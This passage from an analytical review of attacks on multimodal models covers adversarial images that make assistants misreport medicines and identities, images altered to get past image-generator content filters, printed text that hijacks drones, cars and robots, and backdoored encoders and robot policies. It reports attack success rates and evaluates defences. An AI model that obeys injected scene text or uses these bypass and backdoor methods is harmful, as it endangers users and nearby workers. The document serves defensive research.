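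This would also explain the contrast with jailbreak images. Encoders trained on similar photographs and captions must learn to recognize the same things in a picture, and each model's projector learns to convert that meaning into a form its own language core can use. A false but ordinary meaning can reach the language core in the same way. The vectors that make a model stop refusing have no everyday use, so nothing in training makes them similar across models.

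### The perception oracle

Users tend to trust an assistant's account of a picture, so an attacker who controls what the assistant perceives can pass off a falsehood as the assistant's own honest judgement. Zhang and colleagues call this *authority laundering*. An attack succeeds if the answer serves the attacker's purpose and human observers see only what the attacker wants them to see, which is usually an ordinary picture.

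To find the limits of such attacks, the paper defines a hypothetical attacker, the *perception oracle*, with complete control over perception. The oracle chooses one picture for the observer and another for the model, and in some settings it also chooses the question. The model keeps all its rules and answers honestly about the picture it receives.

We write A(v, q) for the honest answer to question q about picture v. When someone else asks the question, the oracle can obtain A(v, q) for any picture v it chooses, but no other answer. A real attacker has to imitate v by altering a picture that the observer also sees, so no attack of this kind can achieve anything the oracle cannot.

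The oracle could make an aligned model give dangerous medical advice. A user shows the model a box of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, and asks whether it is safe during pregnancy. The oracle gives the model a picture of a prenatal supplement instead. The model honestly answers yes, and the user thinks the answer is about the acne medicine.

The oracle fails if the attacker wants an assistant to announce that a living billionaire has died. When a user asks who died today, the assistant can look up the news. No image would make the false report an honest answer, so even an attacker with complete control over the image can't get the assistant to give it.

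The result changes if the attacker also controls the question. Readers see a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, while the model receives a photograph of a particular man. The attacker asks who this is, and the model correctly names the man in the photograph. Readers conclude that he has died, although the model never said so.

An oracle can show the warehouse robot an empty aisle and make it drive at a worker. But if the robot needs a supervisor's electronic approval to enter a locked area, a false picture can't get it through the door, because no picture counts as that approval. Developers can use the oracle this way to list the actions that an image alone can trigger. The bound assumes that the model follows its rules, so it doesn't cover pictures that also work as jailbreaks.

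### How well the attacks work on commercial models

Zhang and colleagues ran two tests across several models. In the first, they altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the first moon landing, to match the phrase "fake news", then asked each model five times whether each photograph was authentic. In the second, they made 90 pictures by altering photographs of ten public figures so that each person resembled, to an encoder, each of the other nine in turn. They then asked the models who was in the pictures.

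| Model | Real event called fake | Chosen false identity accepted | True identity missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | Excluded | Excluded |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | Excluded | Excluded |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not tested | 22.2% | 84.4% |

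The study excluded Claude and GPT from the identity test because they refuse to identify people in pictures.

The photograph results are hard to interpret because the comparison gives no rate for the unaltered photographs, so we can't tell how much of each figure the alteration caused. The files had also been altered, so ChatGPT's reply that the moon landing photograph looked "altered / synthetic" accurately described the file, even though the landing was real. Some answers may therefore reflect visible noise and have little to do with the phrase "fake news". A fair control would add equally strong noise with a neutral target.

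The identity test doesn't have this problem, because noise alone would not lead a model to name one particular wrong celebrity. It also used every possible pairing, so the researchers could not favour the easy ones. Preventing the model from recognising someone was much easier than making it identify them as a chosen celebrity.

Other cases are closer to what agents do. In a test of the pregnancy example, five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged the acne medicine in the altered picture safe in all five attempts. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised it and gave a warning. The researchers also placed an altered picture of a toy sweet watch in a screenshot of Amazon search results. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent, recommended it over real smartwatches and called it "more premium". Neither the assistants nor the agent broke a rule.

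The same technique bypassed content rules. Three image generators refused to make cartoon versions of ten explicit pictures. After the researchers altered the pictures so that their encoder vectors resembled those of dolls or teddy bears, the generators accepted between 70% and 100% of the requests, and the cartoons kept the explicit content. The part that checks requests seems to rely on the encoder's vectors, while the part that draws the cartoon follows the visible content.

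### Where the attack fails

The clearest weakness of these attacks is prominent text, because current models read text in images well and the words contradict the false picture. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model they tested. They had to alter the whole screenshot, including its text. Even then, when asked what the article said, the model read the headline and identified the right person. Medicine boxes, which carry large lettering, needed a change four times as large as the study's usual limit of 8/255.

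Long answers can also expose the attack. Grok recommended a worn-out, unbranded pair of shoes over a new pair and praised the worn pair's "Air Jordan styling", an error an attentive buyer would notice. This safeguard depends on a person comparing the answer with the picture, and an agent that acts by itself may have nobody to do that.

Very small changes rarely work. When changes were limited to half the usual size, almost no picture in the identity test produced the chosen false name, although one product attack still fooled most models. The larger changes these attacks usually need can leave visible traces in high-resolution pictures.

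Zhang and colleagues call their success rates strict lower bounds, since a real attacker could test many versions in private and use the best one. That is reasonable for a determined attacker who can freely choose the pictures. But the researchers hand-picked suitable pairs of pictures for most of the case studies, so those results may overstate success on a picture the attacker cannot choose.

### Newer models

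More recent commercial models remain vulnerable. In August 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues tested each of five such models on 1,000 pairs of pictures (*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, 2026). The attack success rate averaged 66.7%, with 55.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 59.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 61.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

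The study counted an attack as successful if another language model judged that the model's description of the altered picture broadly matched its description of the target picture. Chance matches seem to be rare, because the weakest attack in the paper scored only 0.1% on six slightly older commercial models. But it is easier to get a matching description than a specific false verdict about a medicine or a person. The study also allowed changes twice as large as Zhang and colleagues usually did, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

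In the study, the same attack had an average success rate of 75.0% on the six older models. The rate fell from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5 and from GPT-5.5 to all three versions of GPT-5.6, but rose slightly from Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.7 Flash. Better attacks matter more than these differences between models, because the strongest earlier method averaged only 45.2% on the five newer models. The study did not test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and the mixed trend gives little basis for guessing their rates.

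### Is refusal training irrelevant?

Zhang and colleagues reject refusal training as a defence against their attacks. They also argue that the attacks exploit alignment, because a model can lend credibility to an attacker's content only if it has a reputation for honesty.

The argument that an attack can exploit a model's alignment holds for assistants that people consult, because greater trust in the model makes a false answer more persuasive. It holds less well for physical machines. A robot that drives at a worker does the same damage whether or not people trust it, so the attack bypasses the robot's safety training without gaining anything from that training.

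The dismissal of refusal training is right when the training teaches a model to recognise harmful content. The generators refused every original explicit picture but accepted most of the altered versions.

But the study's own results show that one kind of refusal helps. Claude's and GPT's rule against naming people applies no matter whom the model perceives, so changing the perceived person doesn't get around it. In the thought experiment, the rule makes some answers unavailable to the oracle.

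The protection was uneven, however. Both models declined to name the person in an altered news article about a drug arrest. But when shown an altered obituary of a South Korean actor, both named the wrong man in every attempt, although the article's text gave the actor's name. The rule also blocks honest requests to identify people. Refusal training can therefore limit what a model does in response to an altered image, but it can't stop the model from misreading the image.

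### Could a model learn to doubt what it sees?

A real attack leaves traces that the oracle would not. Zhang and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking a portrait of a woman next to a version altered to resemble a man. All three models described two different people. When the researchers asked which picture was manipulated, all three chose correctly and pointed to visible noise.

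So the evidence of tampering reached the language core, but the models didn't use it to question what they perceived. Training might teach them to do so, but the gain would be modest, since knowing that a picture has been altered doesn't reveal what it originally showed. The test was also easy, because the models had the original for comparison and knew from the question that one of the pictures was manipulated. An attacker who expected such a check could try to reduce the noise.

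A model trained to abstain may also do so for the wrong reason. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models questions that could not be answered from the accompanying pictures. Telling the models to refuse when the picture gave too little evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points. Telling them more generally to refuse questions that "should not be answered", without mentioning evidence, raised refusals by 18 to 41 points. Much of the increase may therefore come from a greater willingness to refuse rather than a better grasp of what the picture shows.

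Further training raised refusals more than instructions did, but the trained models sometimes refused and attempted an answer in the same response. A more targeted method, which shifted each model's internal vectors towards those of its own natural refusals, had a smaller effect but didn't make the models refuse ordinary requests to describe a picture.

None of the images in that study had been attacked, and misperception is a harder case. The models in the study could in principle detect that something was missing. A successful misperception attack gives the core a complete and plausible picture, so a model that has learned to abstain when evidence is missing may not abstain. Training on attacked images would address the problem more directly, but that would be an attempt to make the encoder robust.

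Making a model more suspicious can also help an attacker. In the test with historical photographs, the attacker wanted the models to distrust real pictures, and a more suspicious model would have distrusted them more often. Stopping when in doubt is the safe choice for the warehouse robot, but an attacker who can't make it hit a worker could still keep it stopped in the aisle all day.

Cross-checking works only if the second source doesn't depend on the same pixels, which rules out searching the web with the altered picture. Google's image search returned results about Elon Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump, and Google, Yandex and Bing all returned generic results for an altered photograph of the serial killer Ted Bundy. In the news article example, however, the model recovered the right name by reading the headline and looking up the full text. Developers could train models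 to make such checks before acting on a picture, but some pictures, such as a photograph of an aisle, have no headline to check.

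## Can written text in a scene take command of an agent?

Current models read text in pictures well, which helps them when a headline or label contradicts a falsified photograph. The same skill also allows visual prompt injection, in which an agent obeys text in the scene as an instruction. In published tests, such text has redirected simulated drones, driving agents and small robotic vehicles, often in more than half of attempts. Those tests used models that are now old, and newer models that operate computers resist injected text much better. The problem is harder for robots because they have to obey some of the signs they see.

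### The robot sees correctly and still goes wrong

Unlike a misperception attack, a visual prompt injection leaves the language core with an accurate account of the scene. Suppose the warehouse robot sees a worker in the aisle and a sheet of paper with a written order to drive at the worker. F(w) represents both. The robot obeys only if the core treats the text as an order from someone entitled to give it.

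Conventional software separates trusted commands from untrusted data at a *trust boundary*. A language model has no such boundary inside it, because it reads its task and the scene in one sequence. It learns to give them different authority only through training.

GPT-4o made this error in a test where it chose the actions of a small robotic car. It described a vehicle blocking the car's way, noted that moving forward could cause a collision, and read a printed sign correctly. It then told the car to drive on because it took the sign to mean that this was safe. Safety training could address this failure, unlike misperception, by teaching the core to give the obstacle more weight than the sign. But the core also needs some way to know which signs have authority.

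### CHAI: drones, driving and a robotic car

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CHAI* ("command hijacking against embodied AI"). They used a program to search for text that would work across many views of a scene. Their attacker can't touch the robot or its software, but can query the model it runs on in advance and knows the robot's standing instructions.

The attacks targeted four agents. A drone had to choose between two rooftops for an emergency landing, one empty and one crowded. DriveLM, a driving agent, asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera views before picking an action. CloudTrack, which follows vehicles from a drone, uses a vision-language model to decide which car matches a description. The fourth agent was the robotic car, which had another vehicle in its path. Each agent ran on GPT-4o and, separately, on InternVL2.5-8B, an open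 model.

An attack succeeded if the model gave the output the attacker wanted. The researchers also counted how often the model gave that output without any sign. For the first three agents, the table shows results on images that the search had not used:

| Agent | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
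| Drone tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, two set-ups | 4.3% | 87.8% and 92.5% | 17.4% | 54.3% and 42.1% |

The paper's headline figure is 95.5%, for tracking, but its own results don't quite support this. They give 92.0% and 92.5% for the two models, even on the images used in the search. UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, repeats the 95.5% and gives 68.1% for drone landing, where the paper has 72.8%. The variation in the results matters more than these discrepancies. With InternVL, the driving agent gave the attacker's chosen output a third of the time without the sign, and the sign added only 18 percentage points.

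These rates are for single images, but a moving robot sees a sign many times, so Burbano and colleagues also simulated whole flights. The drone always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of flights when there was one. Seeing the scene from changing angles did not lead it to correct the mistake.

The attack works mainly through the meaning of the text, whereas an adversarial patch needs no readable meaning. Optimising only the appearance of poorly chosen text gave a 6.3% success rate against GPT-4o in the landing task, compared with 72.8% for the full method.

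Some of these attacks make false claims instead of giving orders. In the tracking test, the text gave a car a false identity, and in the simulated flights it made a false claim about a roof. An agent trained to ignore every order in an image could still believe such claims. These cases lie between injection and misperception, because the encoder reads the words correctly but the core ends up with a false belief. To resist them, the core has to check the claim against the rest of the picture, such as the people standing on the roof.

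### Does printed text work as well as digital text?

Most of the CHAI results come from text that the researchers added to images digitally, but printed signs worked about as well. GPT-4o followed printed signs in the robotic car test slightly more often than digital signs in the driving test, and InternVL followed them about as often or somewhat less. The comparison is rough because the tasks were not identical.

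In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack in which the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. They ran it in two simulators against ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2, as the models answered questions, planned tasks and navigated. Success rates ranged from 16% to 98%, and most were above 70%. Claude 3.5 Haiku resisted best, at 16% to 35%, though the researchers suspect that it read the text less well.

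They then put six of the models in charge of a small ground vehicle. In navigation tasks with printed text, the attack succeeded 80% to 98% of the time, averaging 93.5%. The same six models averaged about 94% in simulated outdoor navigation and 89% indoors. The physical attack succeeded 81% to 99% of the time at one metre, but only 5% to 36% at five metres and 3% to 31% at a steep viewing angle. The paper calls the attack highly robust to changes of viewpoint, but the results at a steep angle contradict this.

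Ling and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a target word appeared in the model's output. This measure is reasonable for navigation, where the model has to answer with one of a few movement commands, but too generous for questions, because a model that only reports what a sign says would also count as hijacked.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, used a stricter measure. They asked models to describe the view from a moving camera, and counted an attack as successful only if the model obeyed the text or described the scene falsely because of it. In virtual offices, homes and neighbourhoods, the average success rate was between 58% and 67%, depending on the models and the camera's route. With real objects in real rooms and streets, the rate was 55.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 52.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, about ten points below their virtual rates. The real set had 216 images,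 some of them digitally altered copies, and no robot acted on the descriptions.

At close range, then, an attacker loses little by using printed text instead of digital text. Burbano and colleagues point out that small pixel changes often fail amid real-world noise. Readable text is more robust because people design it to survive printing and photography.

### Agents that read a computer screen

A computer-use agent receives screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes, so anyone who can put text on a page, in an email or in an advertisement can try to give it orders. Separating instructions from data is easier here than for a robot, because instructions come from the user and the developer, and everything on the page is data. The agent still has to follow some of the text on the page, such as directions for filling in a form, but only to complete the user's task.

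In February 2026, such agents were still easy to hijack. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

The two rates without safeguards also show that the attempts were not independent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one in 25 would succeed more than 99% of the time. Some scenarios must therefore be much harder to break than others, and a single average doesn't show which ones are easy to break.

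Later models did much better. According to The Decoder, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. Opus 5's browser result isn't directly comparable with the February figures because the tests differed.

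OpenAI separates *direct* injection, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, from *indirect* injection, in which the instructions arrive in material such as web pages, emails and files. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the scores OpenAI published for GPT-6 Sol in October were 99.99% robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones, so about 2.9% of indirect attacks succeeded. Both models rank instructions almost perfectly when a user gives them and slightly less well when they appear in the material the agent is working on.

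These averages cover several routes into the model, and none isolates text an agent read from the pixels of a screenshot, so they are indirect evidence about signs in a room. They also measure only whether the model ignores text it should ignore, so a model that disregarded all text in its surroundings would get a perfect score.

### Some signs deserve obedience

A robot that used such a model would be dangerous. The warehouse robot should slow down for a wet-floor sign even though its task doesn't mention one, and it should ignore an order that a stranger has taped to a shelf. Burbano and colleagues give the example of road workers who direct traffic with signs. The camera shows where the words are, but not who put them there or whether that person had the authority to do so.

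Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, built a test around this problem. They call text in a scene *helpful* if following it produces a plan that meets the safety constraints, even if the plan departs from the user's request. They call it *misleading* if following it makes the agent abandon the user's aim for no good reason or do something unsafe. The same direction to turn may lead a car around a roadblock in one scene and over a cliff in another, so no list of permitted phrases can solve the problem.

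They gave seven models a user's instruction and an image with text that conflicted with it. The tasks were image editing and robotic manipulation. An injection succeeded if the resulting plan was closer to the text's goal than to the user's. The table shows how often the models followed each kind of text, with and without a defence described below:

| Model | Misleading text followed | Helpful text followed | Misleading, with defence | Helpful, with defence |
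|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

Without the defence, GPT-5 followed no misleading text, but it also ignored nearly all the helpful text. A separate check confirmed that it could read the words, but it did not use them in its plans. Its perfect resistance is therefore little evidence that it can tell misleading text from helpful text. GPT-4o followed more text of both kinds and came closest to distinguishing them.

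GPT-4o's 8% also looks low next to the 71% to 91% in the CHAI simulations, probably in large part because the tasks differed. CHAI's agents had to answer an open question, such as which action the car should take, and the sign supplied an answer. In Chang and colleagues' test, the user had already given a specific order that the text contradicted. Their basic text was also not written to be persuasive. Stronger versions raised GPT-4o's average in the image-editing task to as much as 28.7%, and to 50.7% for one type of goal. A clear instruction from the user seems to give some protection, but not enough to rely on.

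The figures in the table appear to come from the image-editing task, where the helpful text was copyright notices and requests not to edit the picture. The paper reports that the models were more vulnerable in the robot task, so good results with copyright notices are weak evidence that a robot will respect a wet-floor sign.

### Ranking instructions by their source

The simplest defence is to tell the model that text in an image never counts as an instruction. When Li and Chen added such a rule to the prompt, attack success fell from 63.1% to 48.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 65.1% to 43.4% for GPT-4o-mini. A more specialised prompt, with instructions to first find and disregard injected instructions, lowered the rates to 43.3% and 40.7%.

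They also tested two defenses based on the scene's geometry. One looked for text on objects that floated or faced an implausible way, and attacks still succeeded about 40% of the time. The other looked for inconsistencies between successive frames, and attacks succeeded about 50% of the time. Neither is much use against an ordinary object that someone has physically put in the room, because its geometry is correct.

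Li and Chen tested detection by telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to output a code word if an image contained any instructions. It missed every image with injected text and raised a false alarm on 13.9% of the clean ones. To check an image, the model also had to read any injected text, and it apparently followed that text instead of reporting it.

Chang and colleagues had more success with a filter that removed all embedded instructions and warnings. It reduced the success rate of misleading text against a GPT-4o agent to zero, but it also stopped the agent from using helpful text. That loss is acceptable for many screen-reading agents but not for a robot.

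### Separating reading from judging

Their own defence, whose results are in the table, calls the model three times. The first call lists all the text and symbols in the image. The second compares this list with the user's instruction and with safety rules for the setting, then labels the text helpful or misleading. The third makes a plan that follows either the text or the user, depending on the label. Across both tasks, misleading text succeeded in about 2.5% of cases, and most models followed more than 90% of the helpful text.

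The defence needs both of the first two steps. With only the reading step, Gemini followed misleading text 36.0% of the time, up from 5.5%, and Claude followed it 29.1% of the time, up from 11.5%. Copying words out of a picture probably makes them look more like a normal instruction. With only the judging step, both models ignored almost all helpful text.

In a demonstration with a robot arm, an unprotected GPT-4o agent ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint and went ahead with its task. In another, it refused a legitimate task because of a phrase in a nearby artwork, so stray text can disrupt an agent even when nobody is attacking. The defended agent handled both correctly. These two single cases don't establish a success rate for robots.

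Once the second call labels a text helpful, the agent drops the user's instruction and acts on the text alone, so anyone who can make a false warning look official could at least stop the robot. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that models may defer to text that sounds authoritative. They argue that an attacker would have to deceive both the reading and the judging step, but a convincing false warning only has to deceive the judging step, because the reading step is supposed to copy the text faithfully.

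The defence is also weak when the instruction is hidden in pixel noise, because there is no visible text to list. Such attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time when the attacker had full access to Qwen2.5-VL. The defence takes three calls instead of one, and the added delay could be a serious problem for a moving car.

### Training, confirmation and official signs

Burbano and colleagues suggest training models to resist misleading signs, but they tested no defences. The closest evidence comes from screen-reading agents, whose resistance to injected material improved greatly during 2026, though the published rates don't show how much of that improvement came from training on such material. For robots, the training examples would need to include signs that the agent should obey, or the result could be another model that ignores all signs.

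Asking a person before a risky action limits the damage when the model misjudges a text. Tabbit's *OpenAI system card* (2026) lists scores for how reliably GPT-5.6 Sol asked for confirmation when operating a computer: 0.98 for financial actions, 0.99 for high-risk actions and 0.93 in general. Tabbit could not recheck these figures against OpenAI's original. The scores don't measure whether users notice a wrong action before approving it. A robot can't ask about every movement, but it could stop and call someone when following a sign would break a safety rule.

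An operator could also decide in advance which signs the robot should trust. Burbano and colleagues think this kind of authentication is workable only where the people with authority form a known group, as in a household, and not on a public street. A warehouse is closer to a household, and its manager could issue signs that the robot can verify. But a worker who has just spilled oil will write a warning on whatever is at hand, and the robot would have no way to verify it.

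## What if the encoder was tampered with before use?

An attacker who can alter an encoder before it is used can plant a backdoor in it, so that the agent sees normally until a chosen trigger appears. The attacks described so far don't require such tampering. In published tests, one backdoored encoder made models mistake almost every image containing the trigger for a picture of the attacker's choice, and further training on clean data barely weakened the effect. There seems to be no public record of a real attack of this kind.

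### One file in many products

Good encoders are expensive to train. CLIP, for example, was trained on more than 400 million image-text pairs. Most developers therefore download a finished encoder, and many then freeze its weights. Robot models use encoders from the same few families. The survey of robot-model attacks by Li and colleagues lists OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and SpatialVLA as using SigLIP encoders, and the open model in *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (2026) uses the newer SigLIP2.

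These products don't all use the same encoder file. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) describes two robot policies, SmolVLA and π0.5, that use different versions of SigLIP. A tampered copy of one version would reach only the products built on that copy, even though the language cores of those products could all be sound.

### What a backdoored encoder made models say

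Liu and Zhang (2025) tested such an attack, called BadVision, in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*. Their attacker has a copy of a public encoder and some ordinary images, but knows nothing about the products that will use the encoder. The trigger is a single faint noise pattern, within the usual limit of 8/255, that works on any image. When the pattern is added to an image, the encoder produces vectors that resemble those of a target picture.

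LLaVA-1.5, built on a backdoored CLIP, described pictures of a bus, a boat and two men practising martial arts as a painting of a smiling woman, "possibly a portrait of Mona Lisa". Across five sets of images, its captions matched the target picture 100% of the time. The captions from MiniGPT-4, which is built on a different encoder, matched it 98% to 99% of the time.

Without the trigger, LLaVA performed almost normally:

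| Test (score) | Clean encoder | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 91.2 | 86.6 | 1.6 |
| Flickr30k captions | 71.8 | 67.1 | 0.6 |
| VQAv2 questions | 78.5 | 78.4 | 35.1 |
| GQA questions | 62.3 | 61.7 | 34.4 |
| POPE, random objects | 86.9 | 86.8 | 1.2 |

The scores of about 35 on triggered questions overstate what the model could still see. Over a third of those questions had yes-or-no answers, and the model got 54% of them right, which is close to chance. It answered 15% of the open questions correctly. The paper reports an average loss of 1.4 points without the trigger and a relative error of 77.6% with it, but its full table of eight tests gives about 1.8 points and 86%.

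A developer who tested only question answering would notice nothing wrong. The backdoor also worked every time in a larger version of LLaVA built on the same encoder, with no further effort by the attacker.

### What can safety training notice?

Let F be the clean front end and F′ the tampered one. For an ordinary scene *w*, F′(w) is close to F(w). When the attacker adds the trigger *t*, F′(w + t) is close to F(w\*), where w\* is the scene the attacker wants the core to perceive. Safety training uses images without the trigger, so the core learns almost exactly what it would have learned with F, and it gets no examples that could teach it to distrust triggered input.

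In a driving example, Liu and Zhang asked LLaVA whether it could keep its speed in a scene with a red light. With the clean encoder, it said no and mentioned the light, but with the backdoor active, it said yes and described a tree-lined road. Keeping its speed would have been reasonable on the road it perceived.

The vectors of triggered images don't exactly match the target picture's. In CLIP, their similarity to it was about 0.85, where 1 means identical direction, compared with 0.29 for ordinary images. The core could in principle learn to recognise the remaining difference, but only from examples of it. Prominent text often defeats attacks on an untampered encoder, but it may help less here because the backdoor can replace the words along with the rest of the picture.

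### What the attacker needs

This attacker has to get a tampered file into a product and later show that product the trigger. Someone who can only alter a scene or a picture skips the first step, but their attack is much less reliable. When Liu and Zhang used a single noise pattern of the same strength against clean encoders, it produced the target description in 10% to 53% of LLaVA's captions and at most 3% of MiniGPT-4's.

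To use BadVision's trigger, an attacker must also control the image file. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that the trigger may not survive the processing that images undergo online. Backdoors in robot policies can use ordinary objects as triggers instead, so activating one may only require leaving an object on a table.

### Do robot backdoors survive fine-tuning?

*BadVLA* (2025) presented the first untargeted backdoor for vision-language-action models, in which the trigger makes the robot fail at its task. Later attacks cause specific behaviors. GoBA redirects the robot to a different goal when it sees a certain object, and DropVLA makes it open its gripper.

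Buyers usually fine-tune a robot policy on their own demonstrations, which can erase a backdoor. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* that the trigger never appears in the buyer's data, so fine-tuning tends to weaken the link between the trigger and the planted behaviour. But they built a backdoor for image classifiers that worked nearly 100% of the time on most tasks even after fine-tuning.

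Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, found the same weakness in robots. Their attacker controls the base model before release and has no access to it afterwards. Fine-tuning changed the vision encoder, projector and language model 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movement, and a backdoor in the stable parts survived. These were the attack success rates after fine-tuning on clean data:

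| Policy | BadVLA | Zhou and colleagues' backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, simulation | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| π0.5, simulation | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA-4B, simulation | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA, real robot arm | 36.6% | 79.8% |

"Success" here means that the robot fails. If *s* is the attacked policy's rate of completing the task and *c* is a clean policy's, the measure is

ASR = (1 − s_trigger / c_trigger) × (s_normal / c_normal)

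with a maximum of 100%. The second factor lowers the score if the backdoor damages normal performance. In one real task, knocking over an object, the trigger reduced completion to 8%, compared with 45% for the clean policy, and normal completion was 44% against 46%. That gives 78.6%. The real-robot figures start from a low base, since the clean policy completed only 29.3% of tasks on average. They show that the robot stopped working, which is less than showing that an attacker could direct it.

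Some published backdoors are hard to reproduce. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, rebuilt four of them on a smaller policy. One had no effect, and BadVLA succeeded 82% of the time on one dataset but 38% on the other.

They also built backdoors that one word in the instruction switches on and another switches off. The backdoors succeeded in 63% to 71% of cases when on, and behaviour was close to normal in 86% to 95% of cases when off, even with the physical trigger present, so someone who came across that trigger by accident might see nothing unusual. Their attacker alters a fifth of the training demonstrations. The figures come from 100 single moments per dataset, not completed tasks.

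### Backdoors in the model's code

A downloaded model can include program code as well as weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor placed in that code. The backdoor does nothing until a chosen word or character appears in the text, so performance without the trigger is unchanged. With the trigger present, two vision-language models refused harmless requests at least 98.7% of the time and judged every harmful test image harmless.

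This attack uses a text trigger and changes the language components, not the encoder. It is relevant here because it reaches the user by the same route as a backdoored encoder, and checking only the weights could miss it. The attack assumes that the user allows code bundled with the downloaded model to run, which many legitimate models require.

Reading the code is a poor defence. In one study, fourteen machine-learning practitioners compared clean and backdoored versions of two models' files. Before they were warned, none raised a security concern, and most preferred the backdoored version of each model. After they were warned and given five more minutes, one person found one of the two backdoors. The sample was small and the time short, but the reviewers had only four files to inspect, far fewer than a real download contains.

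### Checking where a file came from

A publisher can sign a model file cryptographically, and the user's software can then check that the file hasn't changed. This check would catch an altered copy of CLIP that someone passes off as the original, however subtle the backdoor. It would miss a backdoor that was already in the model when the publisher signed it, whether the publisher planted it or unknowingly trained on poisoned data. It also doesn't help with a modified encoder from an unknown source, which has no trusted original to match.

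The signature has to cover code and configuration files as well as weights. Liu and Zhang urge developers to use certified sources. But none of these studies tested signing, so the case for it is based on how signatures work rather than on a measured detection rate.

### Searching for the trigger or using a second encoder

Some detectors search for a trigger without knowing what it looks like. One of them, DECREE, looks for a small pattern that makes an encoder produce nearly the same vectors for many different images. It divides the size of that pattern by the largest possible size and treats a result below 0.1 as a sign of a backdoor. DECREE detected an older attack, BadEncoder, in both encoders that Liu and Zhang tested. It missed BadVision, whose backdoored CLIP encoder scored 0.220, almost the same as the clean encoder's 0.223.

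BadVision was designed to evade DECREE. A version without the evasion scored 0.051, so DECREE would have detected it. Liu and Zhang ran no other detector. They ruled out Neural Cleanse and ABS because both need a fixed list of classes, which an encoder for a language model doesn't have.

Comparing the encoder with a second one from an independent source could expose a backdoor if the two give different results for the same image. None of these studies tested this, but BadVision's control experiment suggests it might work, because similar noise usually failed to make models with clean encoders describe the target picture. The comparison would have to use descriptions or other outputs, because vectors from different encoders can't be compared directly. A second encoder would help less against a robot backdoor outside the encoder, because both encoders may identify the trigger object correctly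 while the policy still misbehaves.

### Retraining

Ordinary fine-tuning gives little protection against a backdoor. Liu and Zhang fine-tuned their backdoored CLIP on 30,000 clean images, and the attack still succeeded about 94% of the time. Zhou and colleagues reset up to 20% of their policy's components, and their attack still succeeded 90.4% of the time. With heavy image compression, it succeeded 87.5% of the time, probably because an object remains recognisable without fine detail.

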